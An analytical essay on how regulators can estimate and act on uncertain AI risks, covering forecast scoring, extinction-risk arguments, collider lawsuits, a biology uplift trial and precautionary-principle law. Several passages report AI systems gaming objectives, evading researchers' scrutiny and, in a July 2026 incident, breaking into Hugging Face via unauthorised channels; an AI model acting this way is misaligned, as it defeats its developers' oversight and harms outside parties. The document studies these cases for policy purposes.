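Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%, even for an event with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities distributed evenly between 0 and 100%. A judge scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the judge would need on the order of 100 million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of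 seeing F score better than G. With the Brier score, which is based on the squared error, she would need about a trillion.

If G's minimum is *ε*, here 0.01, he goes wrong on only a fraction *ε* of events. His average loss on those events is also proportional to *ε*, so his average loss over all events is proportional to *ε*². Both scores also vary widely depending on which events occur. Averaging over *n* forecasts reduces that variation only by a factor of √*n*, so the number of forecasts needed grows as 1 ÷ *ε*⁴, which is 100 million. Including the constants omitted here brings the number closer to 2 billion.

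But most forecasting tournaments ask everybody the same questions, and that changes the result enormously. F and G then get identical scores on every event with a true chance of 1% or more. The luck that swamped the comparison cancels out, and only the rare events separate them. F's average advantage per event is about *ε*² ÷ 4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about *ε*² ÷ 4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, his average advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of forecasts needed is therefore:

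**1.645² × (*ε*² ÷ 4) ÷ (*ε*² ÷ 4)² ≈ 10.8 ÷ *ε*² ≈ 108,000**

Only about 1,080 of those events have a true chance below 1%, and the others contribute nothing. If the judge asked only about such events, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1%, she would need only 10.8 ÷ *ε*, or about 1,080, forecasts. Around 5 of the events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply about 11, a gap she could see without elaborate scoring.

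Larger overestimates can be detected with even fewer forecasts. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the judge can rule out the 1% figure with 95% confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". It is undetectable in the comparison they describe, but a judge who can choose the questions can detect it.

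The hospital regulator could use this by asking forecasters each month for the chance that each of several hundred hospitals will lose its patient records to an attack. After a year or two she would know who exaggerates. But one piece of malicious software can hit 50 hospitals at once, and she would have to count that as one event, not 50. The figures above are for independent events, so she might need many more forecasts in practice.

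She still can't tell from this whom to believe about extinction. Nobody can collect a thousand extinction forecasts and see how many come true, and skill at predicting hospital attacks may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on this point is well supported, including by the results of the tournament's short-term questions.

They also suspect that forecasts of extinction tend to be too high. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to report a number near the top of it. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 1,000,000. He can expect the best score if he reports the average, which is about 0.1%, or a thousand times the value he thinks most likely. A regulator needs this average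 for the expected-harm test, even though it looks exaggerated, because she has to allow for the possibility that the higher estimate is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the risk could also be high, and that a policy should do good in that case too. The reader has a point, because if nobody can check a forecast of 3%, nobody can check one of 0.38% either. A developer who cites the lower figure to show that a restriction is unnecessary would then face the same difficulty as a regulator who cites the higher one to justify it.

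## Harms without precedent, or whose causes keep changing

When nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction, a regulator can still ask how the forecaster got the number. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say the forecaster may have counted similar past events, worked the number out from a theory, or relied on personal judgement. They argue that none of these methods gives a usable probability that AI will cause human extinction.

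### Three routes to a probability

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. That class could be everyone in the same city or only people of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done so by 2015, he pointed out, but a Greek exit would still have belonged to several classes, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency.

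To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, people have proposed reference classes including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and past accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps with the two biggest unknowns, whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that this case differs from others in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

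A theory can replace past cases as the basis for estimating an event's probability if it reliably describes how the event comes about. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, Holmes says before a stakeout that he has a two-thirds chance of catching the suspect. He can give an exact figure because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel.

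Narayanan and Kapoor think this works for only one extinction threat, asteroid impacts, and there it relies partly on past cases. Nobody has directly observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can measure how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. In an invented example, impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. If the pattern holds, an impact with a million times the energy happens about once in 260,000 years. Scientists can then estimate how much energy a global catastrophe would take and use the pattern to work out how often such an impact happens.

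The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on what researchers invent and what governments do about it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to put either into an equation. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as many computations as a human brain. They also have to assume how many computations a brain performs, and their prediction can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control of such an AI.

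That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the extinction tournament gave for their numbers, and found speculation that anyone might offer. Participants suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet so that computers run faster, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and think that a government needs better reasons before it makes companies and the public give something up.

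*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is also a choice. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because the engineers were judging an existing machine and nobody can yet inspect a superintelligent AI.

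### Multiplying the steps

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. He accepts that human extinction caused by AI has no precedent as a whole, but he argues that its steps have precedents. The steps are that someone develops AI more capable than people, that this AI does not share human goals, and that people die out as a result. In his view, a forecaster can estimate the probability of each step from history and multiply the three estimates.

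Tokson cites chess and Go, in which computers already beat people, and the rapid recent growth of AI abilities as evidence that such AI could be developed. He supports the claim that it may not share human goals with examples of a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it and another that evaded researchers' scrutiny by appearing inactive. He adds that companies and human agents often fail to do what the people they work for want. His precedents for extinction are invasive animals that wiped out native ones and the effect of humans on other species, which now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

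Tokson doesn't assign probabilities to the steps. If a forecaster chose 50%, 40% and 30%, the chance of extinction would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. A more sceptical forecaster might choose 10% for each step, which gives 0.1%. A more worried one might choose 90%, 80% and 70%, which gives about 50%. The sceptical and worried forecasters differ by at most a factor of nine on any one step, but by a factor of about 500 on the result, because their differences multiply.

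The steps also affect one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds the AI, and that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, there is a 70% chance that it ends up with the wrong goals and a 55% chance that it then kills everyone. If it is easy to control, those chances are 10% and 5%. The averages for the three steps are again 50%, 40% and 30%, but the chance of extinction is nearly 10%, because AI that is hard to control makes both later steps more likely. Dependence can also lower the result. For example, if AI is hard to control, early failures could frighten governments into stopping the work before anyone finishes building it.

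Another weakness of Tokson's precedents is that most lack a denominator, the total number of cases in which the harm could have occurred. To estimate how often an invasive species wipes out a native one, a forecaster also needs to count the invasions that the native species survived. Similarly, examples of AI systems with the wrong goals show that the failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires a count of the systems that behaved properly.

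His reply still answers the claim that history offers no guide at all, and it shows where people disagree and which evidence would help. If experiments persuaded everyone that the chance of wrong goals lay between 40% and 60%, the range for extinction would shrink from 0.1%–50% to about 0.4%–38%. Even then, the forecast standard would be of little use for a restriction with a break-even probability of, say, 5%. Tokson's own case for regulation uses maximin and doesn't rely on the product.

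### When the argument for safety is wrong

The doubts so far have been about claims that the danger is large. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that very small estimates are open to a separate doubt. Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is correct only if its argument is sound, and the chance that a scientific argument contains a serious mistake is usually much larger than 1 in a billion.

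Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument being sound. The overall probability is then:

***P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* if *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* if not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)**

The report provides only *P*(*X* if *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is 1 in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

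A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though many were rounding or copying errors.

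An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

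Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw that others found in the safety case for a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some physicists had worried that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, using evidence from cosmic rays, which constantly cause similar collisions in space. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that there is any danger.

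Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty has to raise an estimate of 1 in a billion, because almost any value of *P*(*X* if not *A*) will be higher than that. For the same reason, someone who claims that a catastrophe is 99.99% certain should lower their estimate. Ord and colleagues also answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism connecting the two, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the possibilities cancel out.

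The correction matters much less when the estimate is less extreme. In the hospital-network case, suppose the developer publishes a report estimating the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 50 chance of an attack if it is, the overall chance is about 0.02%. That is 21 times the developer's figure but far below the 0.8% at which the delay breaks even. The regulator would need to think the report about 40% likely to be wrong to justify the delay this way.

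Developers can also reduce the problem by offering several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. Physicists did this when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole. The physicists argued that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would carry an electric charge that it couldn't shed, so it would behave like the black holes that cosmic rays would already have created. And if that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But arguments that share some physics aren't fully independent, so the true chance is probably higher.

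### The collider in court

Several people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider before it reached full power, so judges had to decide what to do about a harm that had never happened and would kill everyone if it did. CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, had published a study that found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the study's two authors later put the chance at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and points out that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the number itself.

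Most of the suits failed before anyone considered the physics. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an urgent order in a short email with no reasons (Johnson, 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). Two men also sued the US government in Hawaii, arguing that it should have studied the environmental effects of a project it was helping to fund. The federal district court there dismissed the case in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), and the appeals court agreed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), an unpublished decision that doesn't bind later courts. The appeals court held that a plaintiff must show a credible threat, and that "speculative fear of future harm" isn't enough. It added that the US government had no control over CERN, so its failure to do an environmental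 study would not be the cause if the Earth were destroyed.

In a case before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010), a German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already used, at least until experiments had disproved the warnings. The court agreed that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to trigger that duty, which is close to the inverse rule in *Ethyl*. For a harm of "apocalyptic" size, the court said, scientists must be able to rule the event out for practical purposes. If they discuss an intelligible way for such a harm to happen, or at least can't completely exclude one, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the activity itself.

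The woman lost anyway. The court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their scenarios, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most scientists rejected those assumptions and considered the scenarios refuted. The court held that if officials had to disprove every warning, they couldn't tell the relevant ones from prophecies, and large experiments would become almost impossible. Everyone in a technological society has to bear the residual risk that remains after a responsible assessment.

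This lets the protection standard exclude far-fetched hazards without estimating their probability. Someone has to explain step by step how the harm would happen, and the explanation has to fit what scientists currently accept. The attack on hospital networks easily meets this test, since testers can demonstrate most of the steps. The surgeons' strike fails because nobody can explain why reading a persuasive message would make a whole profession stop work. AI extinction is closer to borderline. Tokson's three steps form an intelligible account, and many AI researchers take it seriously, whereas hardly any physicists did so with the black holes. But the court left the assessment of disputed science largely to the government, so meeting the test wouldn't oblige a judge to order any particular restriction.

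Johnson finds an American precedent in a lawsuit from the 1940s. A railway company in Kentucky sued to stop a coal mine from removing the underground pillars that supported a mountainside above its track. The experts who testified were evenly split on whether this was dangerous. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train, which he would not call probable. The appeals court reversed him. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely but declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

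The trial judge applied something like the probable-harm test, and the appeals court came close to a pure protection standard. Taken literally, the appeals court's wording would stop the trains as well as the mine, since running a railway also gambles with human life. The decision is easier to defend if it depends on the facts of the case. The trial judge himself thought some of the ground would probably slip, and everyone could see what falling rock would do to a train.

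Johnson also shows that an expected-harm calculation can settle little about a danger of this kind. The American judge Richard Posner had estimated whether the Long Island accelerator was worth its cost. He valued its discoveries at $250 million a year, a figure he said he had "plucked" from the air, and the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, based on $50,000 per life. With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, the project had a net loss of $100 million over ten years. Johnson instead used $350 million a year for the discoveries and $35,000 per life, figures not obviously better or worse than Posner's, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

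He proposes that judges, who can't assess the physics, assess the people who made the safety argument. The judges would ask how new the underlying theory is, how carefully the researchers worked, whether they discouraged dissent, and what they stood to gain. A regulator could ask the same questions about a developer's safety report. The answers would help her estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, which is one of the two numbers Ord and colleagues need. They wouldn't give her the second number, the chance of harm if the argument is flawed, because a careless or self-interested developer may still have built a safe model.

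### Novices in a laboratory

An AI harm can also be hard to forecast because its causes keep changing, even when researchers can measure them. One example is the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

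Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

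This is a null result, since a difference that small could easily be luck. But so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Suppose a regulator initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. After seeing these counts, she should still give doubling about a 30% chance.

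The researchers found some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. They combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might hinder people slightly or help them considerably. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

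In mid-2025, giving beginners a chatbot did not let most of them do this work, and it probably didn't multiply their chances by more than about 2.6. This null result is evidence against the claim that the models of the time had turned novices into virologists. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home, and in 40% of cases never showed the AI a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they did the steps separately instead of joining them into one process.

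Forecasters did poorly here too. A group of specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both figures and expected a large effect that didn't appear. In the extinction tournament, both groups had underestimated how soon AI would excel at mathematics. A forecaster could easily make both mistakes by underestimating how quickly models improve on written tests and overestimating how much that helps people do laboratory work.

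### Measurements that go out of date

The models in the biology trial changed while it was running. OpenAI released GPT-5 around the sixth week, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before the end. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly six months after the trial ended. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the newest systems could do, because specialised biology tools have improved and novices are getting better at using AI.

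A regulator who needs a current probability therefore has to adjust an old one. Suppose a study of the hospital model puts the chance of an attack at 0.2%, below the break-even probability of 0.8%, so she allows the release. If better attack tools double the chance every four months, it will be 1.6% a year later, and the delay she rejected would then be justified. But if hospitals' repairs also halve the chance every six months, it will be only 0.4% after a year, and she will have been right to allow the release.

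She can measure both trends, but she has to assume that they continue. Her extrapolation is less reliable than the one for asteroids, because the people involved respond to it. A forecast that attacks will double may persuade hospitals to spend more on repairs, and attackers may then switch to a method that nobody was measuring. A longer record wouldn't solve the problem, because attacks from three years ago involved weaker models and different defences.

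Changing causes affect both standards. Under the forecast standard, the regulator has to show that harm is likely enough during the period when the restriction would apply, and an accurate measurement of last year's risk doesn't show that. A developer who cites last year's null result has the same problem. The protection standard depends less on the changing probability, but it still depends on whether the measure works. A six-month delay that gave hospitals enough time to repair their software last year may be too short if the new models find flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

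### What the break-in at Hugging Face changed

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, they communicated through unauthorised channels, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Until then, a sceptic could reasonably call it speculative that an AI system would escape its test and attack an outside company. The argument is now about how often this will happen and how bad it could be.

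One case is enough to show that the rate of break-ins isn't zero, but the rate can be estimated only roughly from it. If developers had run 10,000 comparable tests and this was the only break-in, the simplest estimate would be 1 in 10,000 per test, but the 95% interval would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, a range of more than 200-fold. Nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable tests there actually were, or whether some break-ins went unnoticed.

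The break-in is stronger evidence on whether current models can get through a working company's defences. In the hospital-network case, the forecasts of 1 in 50 and 1 in 100,000 differ because of doubt about this. If the hospital model is about as capable as OpenAI's, and hospitals are no better protected than an AI company, even the most optimistic forecaster should now move a long way towards 1 in 50. Both assumptions seem plausible, though she would want to test them. The break-in doesn't help her estimate how many criminals will try, or what will happen to patients when they succeed.

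The incident also bears on one of Tokson's steps, because the models pursued their task in a way the developers had tried to prevent. It is a better precedent than a program that deletes data instead of sorting it, since the models got around safeguards and the effects reached another company. But OpenAI was testing the models for hacking, so their behaviour may not show what they would do for an ordinary user. Nothing suggests that they aimed to hurt anyone or could have resisted being switched off, and the incident gives no information about whether a far more capable system would cause extinction.

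The harms now differ greatly in how much of the evidence is direct:

| Harm | What people have observed | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with AI's help | Many cases | How common it is, and how much AI adds |
| A model breaking into an outside company against its developer's limits | At least one case, in July 2026 | How often it will happen, and whether it happens outside tests |
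| An attack that leaves hospitals unable to treat patients, using a new model | The ability to break into a real company | How many attackers will try, and how well hospitals will cope |
| A novice making a dangerous virus with AI's help | A small and uncertain benefit in some laboratory tasks in 2025 | The effect of newer models, and whether a novice could do the whole job |
| Human extinction caused by AI | Systems that ignored their designers' intentions | Whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, lose control of it and be unable to recover |

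Fraud and break-ins are now demonstrated harms, so a regulator who restricts a model because of them can start from actual cases. She still can't assume that every new model will cause them or that her restriction would help. For the virus and for extinction, she still has to extrapolate, and even many cases of fraud would not make either more likely.

But the regulator can check part of the extrapolation. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a theory of rare disasters on the smaller, more common ones it also predicts. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI within ten years and someone who thinks the danger is negligible should each be able to forecast how many incidents like the one at Hugging Face will happen in the next year. If the first predicts 20, the second predicts none, and developers report 15, the regulator has learned something about whom to trust on the causes that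 small and large failures share. She would learn much less about the last step, from a serious loss of control to extinction, because the smaller incidents don't include it.

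## Precaution when no probability can be trusted

A regulator may have to decide about a model long before she has counted enough small incidents to know which forecaster to believe. The best-known advice for this situation is the precautionary principle. Its many versions have little in common except the claim that scientific doubt does not excuse inaction.

### Harm, evidence, remedy and force

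Versions of the precautionary principle can differ in how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it they demand, what remedy follows, and whether they permit or require that remedy.

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on the environment adopted in 1992. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version at the Wingspread conference. Under that version, people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.

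The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* discusses both, along with a version by David Resnik and one that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in order to attack it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes another version, which applies only to catastrophes.

| Version | How bad the harm must be | Evidence needed | Remedy | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
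| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures | Forbids using doubt as a reason to postpone |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, after a look at all the alternatives | Requires action |
| Resnik's | Serious | A scientific argument that the threat is plausible | Reasonable measures | Requires action |
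| Catastrophe version | Catastrophic | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or restrict it significantly | Requires action |
| Sunstein's target | Any risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculation is enough | Regulation, even at high cost | Requires action |

People usually call the Rio version weak and the Wingspread version strong. Rio does not require anyone to regulate. It only rules out one argument, using a triple negative ("lack", "not", "postponing") of the kind that the European Environment Agency criticises in common definitions. But a single scale from weak to strong hides the difference between which harms a rule covers and how much precaution it requires. The Wingspread rule covers a mild rash, which the catastrophe rule does not cover. Faced with a catastrophe, though, someone could satisfy the Wingspread rule with a modest precaution, while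 the catastrophe rule requires a significant restriction. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a similar point using precautions in navigation, arguing that such practices cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger.

A rule that merely permits precaution matters a great deal in court, even though a government could obey it without ever taking precautions. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* borrows the terms "shield" and "sword" for the two uses of the principle in the European Union. A government uses it as a shield when a company challenges a ban, and a rule that permits precaution is enough for this. An opponent of a product uses it as a sword against an official approval, as Sweden did in a case, decided in 2007, about the weedkiller paraquat. This second use needs a rule that requires precaution.

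Alan Randall's general formula for the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, leaves the levels of evidence, threat and remedy blank so that officials can adjust them together. He would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. The medical checks in the cottonseed mills are a good example, because they protected workers and also showed whether dust was hurting them.

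### Antibiotics in animal feed

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), European judges had to decide how much evidence a precautionary ban requires. For many years farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster on less food. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that doctors could no longer rely on these drugs or related ones. In December 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned four of the antibiotics as feed additives and left four others on the market. At that time nobody had proved the link between the additives and resistance in people, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

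Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, had a serious case. Denmark had already banned the drug, although according to the report it relied on, there was no acute threat because Danish doctors weren't yet using antibiotics of that class on patients. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread, and the committee replied that it added nothing. Pfizer accused the EU of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

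The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. Under the central rule, quoted by Segnana (2002) in *The Precautionary Principle*, officials don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". There must be some probability that the harm will occur, though the judges didn't say how much. Officials must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as they can in the time available. If they reject their own scientists' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court held that the Council had met these conditions and didn't have to wait for more research, and it noted that resistance is almost irreversible.

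The maker of bacitracin zinc, another of the banned drugs, seemed to have a stronger complaint because nobody had asked the committee about that drug. The court still upheld the ban because officials already had evidence about other antibiotics that doctors also used to treat people. An AI regulator could make the same argument using tests of similar models, although two models with similar scores may differ more than two related drugs do.

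The judges gave officials wide discretion but did not let them rely on guesswork. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's summary of later pesticide cases, repeats the ban on purely hypothetical reasoning. It adds that officials can't require proof that a product has no risk at all before lifting a restriction, because nobody could provide it.

### Where precaution and the protection standard part

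Both the protection standard and the *Pfizer* rule require a real hazard, but the *Pfizer* rule also requires a scientific assessment of the threat. The hospital regulator would have to consider how closely the test network resembles a real hospital's, whether criminals could get the model to comply, and, at least very roughly, how likely an attack is. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't require the NRC to produce such an assessment before it sets a safety rule.

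Precaution is also a response to doubt. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* notes that people generally hold that the principle doesn't apply when precise quantitative predictions are available. If everyone agreed that exactly one ship in 10,000 sinks each year, the precautionary principle would not apply, but the protection standard would still justify requiring lifeboats.

### Comparing the worst outcomes

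Once there is enough evidence of a threat, the regulator still has to choose between her options. Many philosophers turn precaution into a decision by using maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and needs only a ranking of the outcomes. In the hospital-network case the outcomes, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Nobody attacks | An attack that repairs made during the delay would stop | An attack that succeeds anyway |
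|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | −500 | −500 |
| Delay six months | −2 | −2 | −502 |

The worst outcome of releasing the model is a loss of $500 billion, and the worst outcome of delaying it is a loss of $502 billion. A regulator following maximin would therefore release it. Delay halves the chance of an attack but doesn't eliminate it, so the worst outcome of delaying still includes the attack, plus the $2 billion cost of the delay.

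Sven Ove Hansson found the same pattern in an example about a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, but it would harm the animals that drink there, and the lake might die anyway. Maximin requires leaving the lake alone, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. Others prefer minimax regret, which compares each outcome with the best the regulator could have achieved in the same column. If she releases the model, she could end up $498 billion worse off than she needed to be. If she delays it, she could end up at most $2 billion worse off, so this rule favours delay.

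Maximin also favours the delay if it makes the worst outcome less bad. Suppose hospitals use the six months to make offline copies of their records, so that even a successful attack costs only $50 billion. The worst outcome with the delay is then a loss of $52 billion. But maximin would support the delay at any cost below $450 billion, even if the chance of an attack were one in a trillion.

Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls. There must be no reliable estimate of the probabilities. The people deciding must care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. And the threats must be realistic.

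With the offline copies, the hospital case meets most of these conditions. The forecasts differ by a factor of 2,000, leaving hospitals unable to treat emergency patients is unacceptable, and testers have shown that the threat is credible. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a patient whose cancer the model would have caught cares a lot about those six months. The regulator could answer that $2 billion is small beside the $450 billion that the copies might save. That is reasonable, but maximin was supposed to make comparing sizes unnecessary. The longer a restriction lasts, the more people lose by it, and a permanent ban on advanced AI would give up every cure it might have found. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short delay more easily than a ban.

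*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how the arguments for worst-case reasoning can support giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. A simple rule in that spirit would assign weights to the two extreme forecasts in the original case. Delaying the model has a net benefit of $3 billion if the chance of attack is 1 in 50, and a net cost of almost $2 billion if it is 1 in 100,000. The regulator should therefore delay the model if she gives the pessimistic forecast a weight of at least 40%. She still has to pick the weight, but critics can see it and argue about it.

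### Tokson's case for maximin, and a duty under international law

Tokson wants to apply maximin to AI as a whole. He argues that precautionary regulation can be justified when probabilities are uncertain and a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and that AI is a prime example. He notes that governments already regulate under uncertainty about pandemics, climate change and genetic modification, but accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. To show that the risk is nontrivial, he cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Of the two AI Impacts surveys described earlier, only the later one had a median that high.

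Maximin is hard to apply to the measure Tokson supported. In 2024 he called California's bill SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote a clause that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It might have made a catastrophe less likely, but not impossible, so the worst outcome would have been the same with or without it. Strict maximin therefore gives no reason to pass such a law, just as it gives no reason for the original hospital delay. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers thought AI's uncertain benefits probably outweighed its uncertain harms, but maximin doesn't weigh benefits against harms in that way. His argument is stronger as a case for acting on credible evidence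 of a catastrophe without waiting for a precise probability.

Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI development, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat of extinction is real. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to humanity's existence as well as damage to the environment. They derive the duty by combining this principle with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats to their lives.

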